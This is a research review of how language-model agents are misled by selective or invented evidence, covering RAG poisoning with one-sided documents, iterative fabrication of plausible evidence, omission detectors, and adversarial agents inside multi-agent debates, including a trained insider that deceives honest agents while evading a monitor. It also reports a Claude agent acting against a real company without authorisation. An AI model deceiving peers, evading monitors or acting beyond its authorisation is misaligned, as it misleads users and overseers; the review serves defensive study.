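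The agent's ability to check the dismissal seems to have mattered more. Park and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on write-ups of 11 real vulnerabilities. Most of the write-ups described a made-up protection that would block the attack. The agent rejected the false claims about all three well-documented vulnerabilities, but accepted those about seven of the eight disclosed after its training data ended. It rejected the eighth, about the database software Redis, because it knew how that software works. An earlier model had accepted the same claim.

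Park and colleagues explain this pattern by sorting claims into three levels: those the agent can check against the code in front of it, those it can judge from its own knowledge, and those about the behaviour of software it cannot inspect. The explanation is plausible, but they assigned the levels for the real vulnerabilities partly according to which claims the agent had accepted, so the 11 cases illustrate the explanation more than they test it.

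If it is right, an attacker would choose a rebuttal that the reader can't check. An agent could look up the lozenge doses in the published trials and see that the half-dose criticism applies to only two of them. It would find it harder to check a claim that the other three trials had used lozenges from a spoiled batch.

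## Keeping contradictions and missing context out of sight

An attacker who has no good answer to an inconvenient fact can try to keep it from coming up. The method depends on whether the reader model already has that information.

Suppose the lozenge manufacturer's first draft claims that the lozenge cures a cold overnight. A model trained on text about colds will rate this as unlikely, because colds usually last about a week and have no known cure. The manufacturer can remove the conflict by claiming only that the lozenge ends colds a day sooner, which general knowledge does not rule out. If the model has no information about the five unfavourable trials, the manufacturer can leave them out.

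In both cases the attacker has suppressed a contradiction. The model can catch it by reading carefully if it clashes with what the model already knows, but not if it comes from a trial the model has never heard of.

### Revising evidence until it stops clashing with known facts

Wan and colleagues studied the removal of conflicts with MisBelief, a procedure they introduced in January 2026. They took 200 genuine news articles from each of eight fields, including health, politics and sport, and had GPT-4.1 write three misleading claims about each article. This produced 4,800 claims at three levels:

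- Overt falsehoods contradict facts that a model can be expected to know.
- Claims of mixed accuracy add invented details to accurate context.
- Subtle distortions stay close to the article but shift its logic or leave out key context, which changes the conclusion.

GPT-4.1 then played three roles to produce evidence for each claim. A Planner drafted three short pieces that implied the claim was true. A Reviewer judged whether each piece seemed authentic and flagged conflicts with widely known facts. A Refiner rewrote the piece to address the criticism while still implying the claim. The Reviewer and Refiner repeated these steps for up to five rounds.

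One claim is that a total solar eclipse could disrupt phone signals and internet access across Latin America for several hours. The Planner's draft was a casual comment from someone expecting to be offline that day. The Reviewer objected that eclipses do not directly affect phones or the internet. By the third round, the comment had become an invented report from Chile's national broadcaster, in which astronomers said the eclipse could affect satellite communications and might briefly interrupt service. The Reviewer now called the scenario plausible, although it still asked for confirmation from scientific sources.

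The Refiner responded to the Reviewer's objection without disputing it. It made the predicted effect briefer and less certain, added a mechanism involving satellites, and attributed the whole account to experts. A model that has learned that eclipses don't affect phones has less reason to reject the final version than the original claim.

### How far belief rose

The table shows average belief on the five-point scale, first for the claim alone and then with evidence from the third round. Wan and colleagues count Qwen-turbo with and without reasoning as two of their seven models.

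| Reader model | Overt falsehoods | Mixed accuracy | Subtle distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.19 → 2.86 | 1.70 → 3.65 | 1.94 → 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.42 → 3.13 | 2.17 → 3.88 | 2.39 → 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.19 → 2.51 | 1.80 → 3.34 | 2.00 → 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.20 → 3.00 | 1.83 → 3.58 | 1.90 → 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.67 → 3.18 | 2.41 → 3.72 | 2.56 → 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 1.28 → 3.00 | 1.94 → 3.87 | 2.03 → 4.05 |
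| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 1.38 → 2.37 | 1.97 → 3.17 | 2.09 → 3.36 |

The 93.0% rise that Wan and colleagues report is the average of the 21 percentage increases in this table. The average is highest for overt falsehoods, at 117%, compared with 84% for mixed accuracy and 78% for subtle distortions. This is mostly because overt falsehoods start from low scores. Measured in points, the average increase is about the same at all three levels (1.5, 1.6 and 1.6).

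Qwen2.5-72B ended with higher belief scores than Qwen2.5-32B, which Wan and colleagues take as evidence that larger models can be more susceptible. But the larger model also had higher scores before it saw any evidence, and its scores rose less afterward, by 1.3 to 1.5 points compared with about 1.8 for the smaller model. The evidence that reasoning makes a model more susceptible is stronger, though it comes from only one model. The two versions of Qwen-turbo started within about 0.1 points of each other, and the version with reasoning ended 0.6 to 0.7 points higher.

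The subject of the claim also mattered. GPT-5's average for subtle distortions was 4.08 in sport but only 3.21 in health. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers train models to be especially careful about health. Another possibility is that a model has more information about how diseases work than about one particular match, so an invented sports report is less likely to contradict that information.

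A single piece of third-round evidence raised GPT-5's belief by 85.4%. The procedure also worked on misinformation that GPT-4.1 had not written. For claims from 16 existing datasets, three rounds of revision raised GPT-5's average belief from 1.65 to 3.02.

### What the revisions changed

The Planner's first drafts had almost no effect. Across the seven models, average belief in subtle distortions was 2.13 without evidence and 2.12 with the drafts. One round of revision raised the average to 3.51, and two more rounds raised it to 3.76.

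This jump may not be due only to the removal of conflicts, because the revisions also made other changes. By the third round, the average piece had grown from 23 words to 51. The share that mentioned a date or time had risen from 4% to 44%, and the share that named one of five major news outlets had risen from 1% to 27%. In the eclipse example, a stranger's comment became a television report with expert interviews, which would be better evidence even if the comment had contained no error. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test one version that adds a source and a date but keeps the conflict, and another that only removes the conflict.

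Some rise in belief is also to be expected, because the researchers asked for a judgement based on the evidence supplied. If Chile's national broadcaster had really aired that report, a reader should take the claim more seriously. Scores for true claims with genuine evidence would make the experiment easier to interpret, because they would show how far a model's belief should rise when the evidence is sound.

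MisBelief uses invented evidence, so it tests how models respond to consistent falsehoods rather than to selectively presented facts. An agent that could check its sources would find that the Chilean report does not exist, but that the three favourable lozenge trials are real and accurately described.

People would also need to search. Two misinformation experts rated 200 pieces of the evidence while trying not to consult outside sources, and judged 89.5% at least moderately credible.

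### Factual documents that favour one side

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) tests selective evidence more directly and reports an attack on retrieval-augmented generation that adds factual documents supporting one side of a controversy.

The researchers used 210 questions on 42 contested topics in areas such as public policy and the ethics of technology. The system searched a collection of about 52,000 documents that included arguments for and against each position. The researchers then added two, four, five or seven documents per topic, all favouring the same side. At seven per topic, the added documents made up 18.9% of an average topic's for-and-against material, but only about 0.6% of the whole collection.

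For each question, the search component passed its five highest-ranked documents to the model, which had to answer from those documents alone. A second model classified each answer as supporting the position (+1), neutral (0) or opposing it (−1). The stance score is the average of these values. A score of +0.37 could mean that 37% of the answers supported the position and the rest were neutral.

The main tests used Claude Opus 4.8:

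| Added documents per topic | Share of the topic's for-and-against documents | Score with supporting documents added | Score with opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The score moved further in the attacker's direction with every increase. It was +0.043 in a separate test with no added documents. The gap in score between the two versions of the collection is the clearest measure of the attack, because both versions use the same questions. With seven added documents, the gap was 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.8, about 0.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Llama-4-Maverick, and 0.41 for Gemma-4-31B, whose score moved much less when the added documents opposed the position.

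The attacker needed to supply only some of the five documents the model received. Even with seven documents added per topic, an average of 1.7 of the five came from the attacker when the added documents supported the position, and 1.4 when they opposed it. The opposing documents stayed in the collection, but each added document that ranked in the top five pushed another one out. A user who read the cited sources could confirm their contents without learning which documents the model never received.

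Two features of the design probably made the effect larger than it would be elsewhere. The model had to rely on the retrieved documents, so it could not fill in the missing side from its own knowledge. The questions also had no accepted answers, so the model had no known fact to check the documents against. This lack of accepted answers also limits what the result shows about false beliefs, because an answer that leans towards one side of a genuine controversy is slanted but not necessarily wrong.

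A language model wrote all 588 documents, and two people checked 252 of them for factual accuracy. After resolving their disagreements, the reviewers concluded that every document they checked made verifiable claims that its sources supported. Yang and colleagues built the attack mainly to test a defence that balances the retrieved documents by stance.

### One-sided arguments without any documents

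A simpler experiment shows that a few plain sentences can be enough to change a model's answer. For *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) wrote 132 one-sentence arguments for 30 disputed historical, political and religious questions. He used no rhetorical devices and checked that none of the arguments contained false information. Five open-weight models answered each question 50 times, with and without the three to seven arguments for one side, and he recorded the majority answer.

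When the arguments came in one paragraph before a direct yes-or-no question, gpt-oss-120b gave the answer they supported on 60% of questions, up from 13%. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 10% to 43%, and Mistral 7B from 0% to 10%. With 30 questions, each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

The wording of the question made a large difference. Mistral 7B sided with the arguments on 57% of questions, up from 3%, when it was asked whether it agreed or disagreed. When the prompt stated the position and asked the models to confirm it with a yes or no, they gave neutral responses to almost every question, with or without arguments. An attacker who writes a web page can't choose how users will phrase their questions, so the same page could succeed with one user and fail with another.

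Cisneros-Velarde also tested whether models were merely going along with whatever the prompt seemed to favour, by replacing the arguments with ones written for a different question. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share of favourable yes answers fell from 43% to about 7%, slightly below its level without any arguments. At least that model, then, was responding to the content of the arguments.

In both studies, answers moved towards the selected material. Cisneros-Velarde's models read nothing from the other side, which is the most favourable case for an attacker. Most of those models were small, and none was a current flagship. Yang and colleagues tested more capable models and kept the opposing documents searchable.

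Neither study establishes how much the answers should have changed. The models in these tests received no information about how the material was chosen, so they may have used what they saw reasonably and failed only to account for what else might exist.

### Why the text alone rarely reveals an omission

An agent could protect itself if it could tell from a document that something was missing. For many omissions, this is impossible in principle.

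The text about three favourable lozenge trials is the same whether three trials exist or twenty, so a detector that reads only the text must give the same verdict in both cases. If half of such texts are complete, it will be right half the time. A more capable model might better estimate how often such writers leave things out, but it still could not tell the two cases apart.

Omissions are harder to detect than false statements because they leave no sentence for a detector to compare with other sentences or with its own knowledge.

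Some texts contain clues that information is missing. A review may cite "trial 7" without mentioning the other six, or call a result "better" without naming the comparison. A reader with background knowledge may also notice that a usual topic is absent, such as a medicine's side effects. But an attacker can remove a stray trial number, and from background knowledge the reader can infer only that such information is usually available, not what it is in this case.

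Honest writers also leave out most of what they know, so an omission alone does not show that a message is misleading. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, used a language model to sort the omissions their system found in samples of 500 news items in English and 500 in Chinese. Misinformation more often left out comparative figures and the views of some of the people affected, while real news more often left out the complexity of an issue. Detection therefore requires assessing whether the missing information would change the conclusion.

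### Comparing an article with related coverage

If the missing information is not in the text, a detector has to look elsewhere. Wang and colleagues built OmiGraph to do this with news. It works in four steps:

1. It searches news published in the days before the item for the most similar articles.
2. It splits the item and the articles into short segments.
3. A language model compares segments from the item with segments from the articles, and describes what the item leaves out and the likely reason.
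4. A neural network combines these descriptions with the text and classifies the item as real or fake.

In *Latent Causal Void*, Li, Jian and colleagues (2026) changed the third step by using a language model to identify the missing fact itself. For an article about a violent crackdown on unarmed protesters, the missing fact might be that only two officers were on duty, or that the protesters had tried to storm government buildings. The system compares each sentence with three articles from the previous seven days.

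Both systems used the same English posts from Twitter and fact-checking sites and the same Chinese posts from Weibo. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100. An F1 score is high when a detector finds most items of one class and raises few false alarms. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for real and fake items. BERT is an older, small language model that researchers often train as a classifier.

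| Detector | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 71.1 | 78.5 |
| BERT with OmiGraph, coverage simulated by a language model | 73.4 to 74.2 | not reported |
| BERT with OmiGraph, real coverage | 75.3 | 84.1 |
| Latent Causal Void without other coverage | 74.2 | 84.4 |
| Latent Causal Void with coverage but no description of the missing facts | 75.7 | 86.0 |
| Latent Causal Void, complete | 78.6 | 88.7 |

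Related coverage helps both systems. Removing it lowers Latent Causal Void's score by more than 4 points in each language. Keeping the articles but dropping the written descriptions of what is missing lowers it by about 3 points, so most of the benefit depends on those descriptions.

Much of OmiGraph's gain does not come from discovering facts that an author left out. When a language model simulated coverage by guessing what an item had left out, without any articles to consult, the better version kept about 3 of the 4.2 points that OmiGraph added in English. Real coverage of the event therefore accounts for only about 1 point. The model may have remembered some of the events, or its guesses may have helped the classifier recognise typical features of fake posts.

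It is also unclear how many of the posts mislead by omission. Their labels record only whether a post is real or fake, so a detector can score well by spotting invented claims or a sensational style. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a post claims that Chicago has an official policy of protecting criminals who prey on its residents. OmiGraph flags the post for omitting the city's dispute with the federal government over funding, but a fact-checker could also examine the inflammatory claim directly. The English posts in Li and colleagues' test set also average only about one and a half sentences, so almost any fact in a full article will be missing from them.

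Differences in setup may explain part of Li and colleagues' lead over OmiGraph, because they could not faithfully rebuild that system and used its best published scores instead (76.1 in English and 85.9 in Chinese). Their reported English accuracy of 80.8% also does not match their own scores for real and fake items, which imply about 78.7%.

Both systems also can find a missing fact only if someone else has already published it. They search only for material published before the item appeared, so they cannot use a correction that comes out the next day. When an event is new or few journalists cover it, they have little coverage to compare the item with. If an attacker has filled the available coverage with documents from one side, as in the attack by Yang and colleagues, the comparison may find nothing missing.

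News from the past week would probably not mention any of the five unfavourable lozenge trials. The agent would need a trial register, which can list studies even if no one has written about them. A suitable test of omission detection would give a system access to such a register and pairs of accurate texts, one complete and one with findings removed. It would score whether the system found the missing findings and recognised which ones changed the conclusion.

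## How a mistaken conclusion passes to other agents and decisions

When a shopping assistant accepts that the lozenge shortens colds, it may include that conclusion in a summary that a second agent uses to write a buying guide. The second agent may never see the three trials behind the conclusion or the five that the manufacturer left out, so it can mistake a doubtful inference for an established fact.

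Many systems try to catch such errors by having several agents answer the same question or by asking another model to review their work. Hu and colleagues tested both methods on feeds that Generative Montage had composed from true fragments.

### A vote among five analysts

In the voting test, five separate runs of a model read the same feed, and the system accepted the target claim if at least three of them did. It accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of these claims, depending on the model family.

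To interpret these figures, suppose that each analyst accepts a target with probability 0.74, about the average for the proprietary models, and that the five analysts err independently. The probability of a majority for the target is then the sum of three terms:

- Exactly three accept: 10 × 0.74^3 × 0.26^2 = 0.274.
- Exactly four accept: 5 × 0.74^4 × 0.26 = 0.390.
- All five accept: 0.74^5 = 0.222.

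The majority vote would accept about 89% of the targets, compared with 74% for a single analyst. Independent voting makes the more likely answer even more likely, so it helps only if each analyst rejects the target more often than not. Of the 14 models, only Claude 4.5 Haiku did so, and independent voting would lower its acceptance rate from 42% to about 36%.

The same calculation for each of the 14 models, averaged by family, predicts that votes would accept 75% to 90% of the targets. The actual rates were lower and closer to the families' average individual rates of 65% to 77%. This suggests that errors cluster by claim, with some feeds misleading nearly every analyst and others only a few. For example, if analysts accept half the claims 98% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, a single analyst accepts 74% of the claims on average and a vote accepts 75%.

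When errors cluster in this way, adding more analysts helps little, because they tend to be wrong about the same claims. A unanimous vote is then weaker evidence than it appears. In the worked examples, all five analysts accepted the claim about Ahmed Merabet. All five also accepted that police in Ferguson were running a smear campaign, which they inferred from the release of surveillance footage and a shift in coverage towards the dead man's character.

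### A judge that reads the analysts' reports

Unlike a vote count, a judge can consider the reasons behind each conclusion. Hu and colleagues used a separate run of DeepSeek-R1-14B as the judge and gave it the original feed and the five analysts' reports, including their reasoning and stated confidence. The judge accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the targets, depending on which model family had written the reports.

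The analysts wrote these reports before they saw the target claim, so the judge was not simply counting their votes on it. It still agreed with the majority of analysts in five of the six worked examples. It overruled them only on the Ottawa shooting, where four of the five had accepted the claim that the suspect was a convert to Islam. For the Sydney siege, it accepted the claim about 13 hostages even though two of the five analysts had rejected it.

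DeepSeek-R1-14B accepted fewer targets as a judge than it did working alone as an analyst, when it accepted 76.8%. The reports may have helped it detect weak inferences, or its instructions as a judge may have made it more cautious. Testing a judge that saw only the feed would help separate these explanations. The voting and judging results cover only rumours, so they do not show how often either procedure would reject a well-supported claim.

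### Why agreement from one feed is not corroboration

Two people who read the same newspaper article cannot corroborate what it reports in the way that two witnesses who stood in different places can corroborate each other.

The five analysts were in the same position as the newspaper readers. Counting their reports as five separate pieces of evidence is the same mistake as counting several posts about one lozenge trial as several trials.

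Another analyst can still be useful for checking the reasoning, but it cannot supply a report that the feed omits.

A mistaken conclusion gets harder to spot as it circulates. Hu and colleagues note that agreement between reports can become more visible than their common source. For example, five summaries may use different words and cite different posts, so an agent that receives only the summaries may not be able to tell that they all came from one feed.

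### An adversary inside the group

In these tests, a misleading feed caused the analysts' mistakes. A group may also contain an agent that deliberately misleads the others. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied an early version of this attack in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*. Three agents answered a question separately, then read one another's answers and could revise their own over three rounds. A majority vote decided the final answer. The researchers gave one agent a wrong answer and told it to persuade the others.

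The adversary lowered the group's accuracy by 10% to almost 40%. Its own answer counted in the vote, so it needed to persuade only one other agent. GPT-4o was the most resistant of the five models. Between the first and last rounds, its group accuracy changed by −6.0 to +8.8 percentage points across four datasets, whereas GPT-3.5's fell by 20.0 to 29.6 points.

Better arguments made the attack stronger. When the adversary generated several arguments and a preference model chose the most convincing, GPT-4o's accuracy on one dataset fell by 5.0 points. Without this selection, it had risen by 2.6 points. Amayuelas and colleagues also gave the adversary source text related to the question, the closest their study comes to testing an attacker with real evidence. This had a smaller effect on GPT-4o, whose accuracy still rose, but by only 0.5 points. It made the attack on GPT-3.5 slightly weaker.

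### How many adversaries it takes

In many systems, one agent consults others and then decides alone. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent the opinions of five peers and varied how many argued for the same wrong answer.

The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy on questions from a social bias benchmark about people of different races and ethnicities. In one version, the passage identifies the right person. In the other, it doesn't give enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown". The adversaries always ran on GPT-4o.

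| Peers arguing for the wrong answer | GPT-4o, answer in the passage | GPT-4o, answer left open | o4-mini, answer in the passage | o4-mini, answer left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 59.7% | 47.4% | 82.6% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 51.6% | 23.7% | 71.7% | 27.8% |

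Both models were almost unaffected by one or two adversaries, but their accuracy dropped sharply once the adversaries were in the majority. This happened even with o4-mini, which is a reasoning model. When all five peers were wrong, both models did much better if the passage contained the answer. If it did not, they usually gave up the correct response, which was that nobody could know the answer. An attacker who sends a mixed-evidence message also wants an agent to accept a claim when it should remain uncertain, although the adversaries here only asserted an answer.

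The prompt probably exaggerated the effect because it told the deciding agent to choose an answer based on the other agents' responses. An agent that followed the majority was therefore partly following instructions. An agent told to check each opinion against the passage might do better.

A single adversary could gain influence by writing a longer argument. When Ko and colleagues lengthened the argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell by about 10 points on bias questions whose passages contained the answer, but hardly changed on the open questions. More capable adversaries also did more damage. Qwen2.5-14B scored 78.9% on the bias questions against three adversaries running on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and 69.4% when the adversaries also ran on Qwen2.5-14B.

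The style of argument had less consistent effects. Instructing three adversaries to emphasise credibility, logic or emotion did not make them more effective against Qwen2.5-7B. Against the 14B model, the same instructions lowered accuracy by up to 7 points on the open bias questions but had no effect when the passage contained the answer.

### Persuaders that learn from their targets

These adversaries all relied on instructions, but a persuader can also learn which arguments work. In *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*, Bozdag and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader by trial and error against another model. Its success rate against that model rose from roughly 24% to 93%, but the persuader did far worse against GPT-4o-mini. High success against a training partner can therefore reflect that partner's particular weaknesses.

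Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, trained an agent inside a group to mislead the others. They first trained a small language model on records of earlier debates to imitate the honest agents' replies. The insider then practised against these simulated agents and received rewards when they moved towards a chosen wrong answer. During a real debate, it drafts several messages, uses the simulation to predict how the others will respond, and sends the one with the greatest predicted effect.

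The test used three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B and one insider running the smaller Qwen3-4B. They debated 400 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds, and the researchers repeated the test three times. Only the honest agents' answers counted, so the insider's own vote could not affect the result. Another model read each transcript and tried to identify the insider.

| Attacker in the debate | Honest agents' accuracy | Debates in which the monitor identified the attacker |
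|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | – |
| Best of several arguments, adapted from Amayuelas and colleagues | 57.8% | 27.1% |
| Persuader from *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* | 53.5% | 40.2% |
| Persuader from *Learning to Persuade* | 42.8% | 58.7% |
| Insider trained by Ju and colleagues | 25.4% | 13.0% |

The insider did the most damage and was the hardest to detect. In 68.5% of debates, it led the honest majority to adopt its chosen wrong answer without the monitor identifying it.

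Most of its advantage came from training. An untrained version that did not use the simulation to choose its messages left the honest agents with 61.0% accuracy. Training lowered this to 31.9%, and choosing among drafts lowered it further to 25.4%.

The comparison with the *Learning to Persuade* model is not entirely even, because that model is slightly smaller and its developers trained it on other material. When Ju and colleagues tested both attacks on the kind of questions used to train that model, the two did about equally well. The insider lowered accuracy as much on four datasets outside its training as it did on the original questions.

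Ju and colleagues also tested insiders in a game where agents start at different positions on a number line and try to gather at one point. A trained insider lowered the honest agents' success rate from 45.8% to 14.0%. But an insider that moved at random lowered it to 30.4%, so an attacker can cause much of this drop without persuading anyone.

In the game, the attack was strongest when the insider could communicate with every honest agent, and it failed when the insider had a single contact at the edge of the network.

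### Which attacks used mixed evidence

Of the group experiments described so far, only the voting and judging tests used text built from selected, mostly genuine evidence. The debate attacks used other methods. Amayuelas and colleagues told the adversary to defend a wrong answer. Ko and colleagues told theirs to argue persuasively, even if it had to invent facts or rely on fake authority. The insider trained by Ju and colleagues learned to present derivations that seemed to lead to the wrong answer, assert that answer confidently, and claim that the group had already agreed on it.

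The insider can claim that the other agents have reached a consensus even if they haven't. This tactic exploits the confusion between agreement and corroboration. An agent could check the claim by counting the other agents' answers.

None of these experiments tests whether stating and rebutting the opposing case works especially well in a debate. A suitable test would restrict the insider to true statements from a fixed set of evidence, and give the honest agents either the whole set or only what the insider chose to mention. The answers would also need to depend on the evidence. Agents can calculate or remember the answers to many of the current questions, which gives them a way to resist being misled that a reader of the lozenge text would not have.

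### From belief to advice and action

A false belief does the most harm when an agent acts on it. In tests of MisBelief, a procedure that revises invented evidence until it seems plausible, Wan and colleagues found that models gave riskier advice in 29% of cases. Average belief rose for every model and every type of claim they tested, so models apparently often came to think a claim more likely without giving riskier advice.

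A belief can also change how an agent looks for further evidence. *Persuasion Propagation* reports that agents starting a web research task with an implanted belief searched less and consulted fewer sources than agents starting with neutral material. This could help an author who leaves out evidence. If accepting the lozenge claim makes an agent search less, the agent is also less likely to find the five unfavourable trials.

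Hu and colleagues cite a more serious case that Anthropic reported in September 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise, a Claude agent inferred that a real company was part of the exercise. The company's name resembled the fictional target's, and its systems were accessible from the exercise network. Both facts fitted the agent's conclusion, but neither gave it authorisation. Hu and colleagues describe no hostile author, so the case illustrates the faulty inference rather than an attack.

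### What remains after the attacker stops

An agent can carry a mistaken conclusion into later tasks through its memory and pass it to others through what it publishes. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated network to follow this process. They wrote 540 false claims, ranging from highly plausible to impossible, in eight subject areas. Each claim was that a named thing belonged to a category, such as a product range.

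At the start, a shared simulated web contained only background pages on the topic. A few agents, called fabricators, then published articles that supported the false claim and sent messages to their neighbours. In each later round, an honest agent went through four steps:

1. It searched the web for the claim.
2. It considered the search results, its neighbours' messages and its own memory, then accepted the claim, rejected it or remained uncertain.
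3. It updated its memory with a summary of what it had read and concluded.
4. If it had accepted the claim, it published an article supporting it.

The next agent to search could find this article and treat it as further evidence. An agent that had been misled thus became another apparent source, even though it had made no new observation.

Across ten models and three network layouts, the share of honest agents that accepted a claim reached 96.0% in the most susceptible setting. The layout affected how quickly claims spread. Some claims were accepted by every honest agent in the first round, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to the fabricated articles that all agents could find. Like the five analysts, these agents agreed because they had read the same material.

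When the researchers then stopped the fabricators from posting but left their articles and the honest agents' memories in place, acceptance barely declined. Acceptance also stayed high when the honest agents never published articles of their own, so the spread did not depend on those articles. The fabricated articles, messages between agents and stored memories were apparently enough.

The agents in this network stored summaries of their reasoning rather than complete records, so a conclusion could stay in memory after the evidence for it was gone. If an analyst stored the claim that Merabet was the first victim without noting that it had inferred this, it could later mistake the inference for a reported fact. *ForesightSafety-TIDE*, which Yu and colleagues cite, found a similar effect in a simpler setting, where false testimony about moved objects could persist among honest agents after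 the deceiver had left.

Corrections only partly repaired the damage. In the most successful case, an intervention reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%. Refutations of the specific claim and corrections issued by the platform worked better than general precautions taken before the claims spread.

These claims were fabricated, and the web initially contained little that would expose them. An agent that found several articles supporting one of the more plausible claims, and none denying it, had some reason to accept it. The same thing can still happen outside a simulation. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation in which paid services posted many promotional articles online about a smart wristband that did not exist. Several AI assistants later recommended it as a top choice.

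Mixed-evidence messages might be harder to correct than fabricated ones. A platform can label an article about an imaginary wristband as false, but an article that accurately describes three lozenge trials and omits five others contains no false sentence to label. A correction would have to add the five missing trials and explain how they change the conclusion. It would also have to reach agents that remember the conclusion but no longer have the article.

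## Testing whether the evidence supports the conclusion

A fact-checker would find no false sentences in an article that accurately describes only three of eight lozenge trials. A defence could instead measure how the article influences the model that reads it, or check whether its evidence establishes the conclusion. Hu and colleagues tried both in November 2026. They found that influence alone does not distinguish misleading arguments from sound ones, so they built a monitor that checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

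### Measuring the influence of one post

Take the claim that an airport has closed. A model first judges the claim with no posts, then judges it again after reading a single post. The "belief pull" of that post is the change in the model's log-odds:

belief pull = log-odds with that post alone − log-odds with no posts.

Suppose the model gives the claim a 10% probability with no posts. A post about stranded passengers alone raises this to 50%, one about delayed flights alone raises it to 25%, and one about parking prices alone leaves it at 10%. The pulls are 2.2, 1.1 and 0 nats.

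"Response dispersion" is the standard deviation of the pulls in a feed. It is high when some posts affect the model much more than others. Here it is 1.1 nats.

Hu and colleagues measured dispersion in 223 misleading feeds about 37 rumours and in 464 feeds of ordinary reports from the same events. They ran the feeds through six open-weight models. They compared the two groups by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen misleading feed scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

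Across the pooled models, dispersion had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for the model's belief after reading the whole feed. For Qwen2.5-3B, however, belief after the whole feed had the higher AUROC (0.76 against 0.65). The misleading feeds had already fooled a separate reference model, so the comparison covers only attacks that had worked at least once.

### Deleting the most influential post, then moving it elsewhere

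A post that is persuasive on its own may not matter much within a feed. Hu and colleagues therefore used belief pull to choose which post to remove in the deletion test described earlier. On average, deleting that post lowered the log-odds by 2.73 nats more than deleting a random one. It reversed a TRUE verdict in 15.5% of feeds, compared with 4.8% when a random post was deleted.

They also inserted the influential posts into 349 feeds of ordinary reports. The last column of the table shows how much the log-odds changed.

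| Model | Feeds accepted before deletion | Extra fall in log-odds (nats) | Reversed by deleting the influential post | Reversed by deleting a random post | Change after insertion elsewhere (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.4% | 2.66 | 19.7% | 5.8% | +0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 4.05 | 20.2% | 4.9% | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.7% | 7.71 | 17.0% | 5.8% | +0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 32.7% | 0.08 | 15.7% | 8.5% | −0.01 |
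| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 91.5% | 0.69 | 7.2% | 1.3% | −0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 63.7% | 1.21 | 13.0% | 2.2% | −0.04 |

The percentages of reversed verdicts are out of all 223 feeds. Among the feeds that models had accepted, deleting the most influential post reversed about 26% of verdicts, and deleting a random post reversed about 8%. Most of the misleading feeds therefore still misled models without their most influential post.

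The extra fall averaged 2.73 nats overall, but 4.8 for the Qwen models and only 0.7 for the DeepSeek models. A fall of just 0.08 nats reversed 15.7% of DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's verdicts, probably because the model was already close to undecided. All six models answered with reasoning switched off, so the results may differ for an agent that reasons before it answers.

Inserting an influential post into a feed had no consistent effect. The average change was +0.08 nats (95% interval −0.04 to +0.20), and the direction differed between models. A post about Ahmed Merabet's presence at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack might suggest an early death when the surrounding posts lead up to it, but suggest little among unrelated reports. The researchers did not insert random posts for comparison, so they cannot separate the effect of an influential post from that of a longer feed.

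### Valid evidence produces the same pattern

Unlike the ordinary feeds, the misleading ones were composed around a claim. High dispersion could therefore be a sign of any text that argues for something, even if the argument is sound.

Hu and colleagues tested this with small artificial worlds in which they could compute what followed from the evidence. Each world consisted of entities joined by one kind of relation, such as one event happening before another. If one fragment of evidence places event A before B and another places B before C, together they establish that A came before C. Every attack targeted a relation that did not hold in that world, so no selection of true fragments could establish it.

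They compared four kinds of feed:

- Short fragments: randomly chosen relevant facts, each in a brief fixed format.
- Uncurated narratives: randomly chosen facts that the Writer, Editor and Director of Generative Montage turned into posts promoting a false target.
- Attacks: narratives from the same three roles, which could now search all the facts for the most useful ones.
- Supported narratives: posts from the same three roles, but with evidence that established the target.

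Dispersion separated the attacks from the short fragments well (AUROC 0.90 to 1.00 across eight models) but hardly separated them from the uncurated narratives (0.42 to 0.55). Writing the facts up as longer posts that promote a claim was enough to produce high dispersion, even when nobody had selected them to mislead.

The supported narratives are the more important comparison. Three models read them and correctly accepted the target in at least 96% of cases. The researchers then set an alarm threshold for each model so that 10% of its short-fragment feeds exceeded it. The table shows how many of the other feeds exceeded the same threshold.

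| Model | Attacks flagged | Uncurated narratives flagged | Supported narratives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 71% | 81% |

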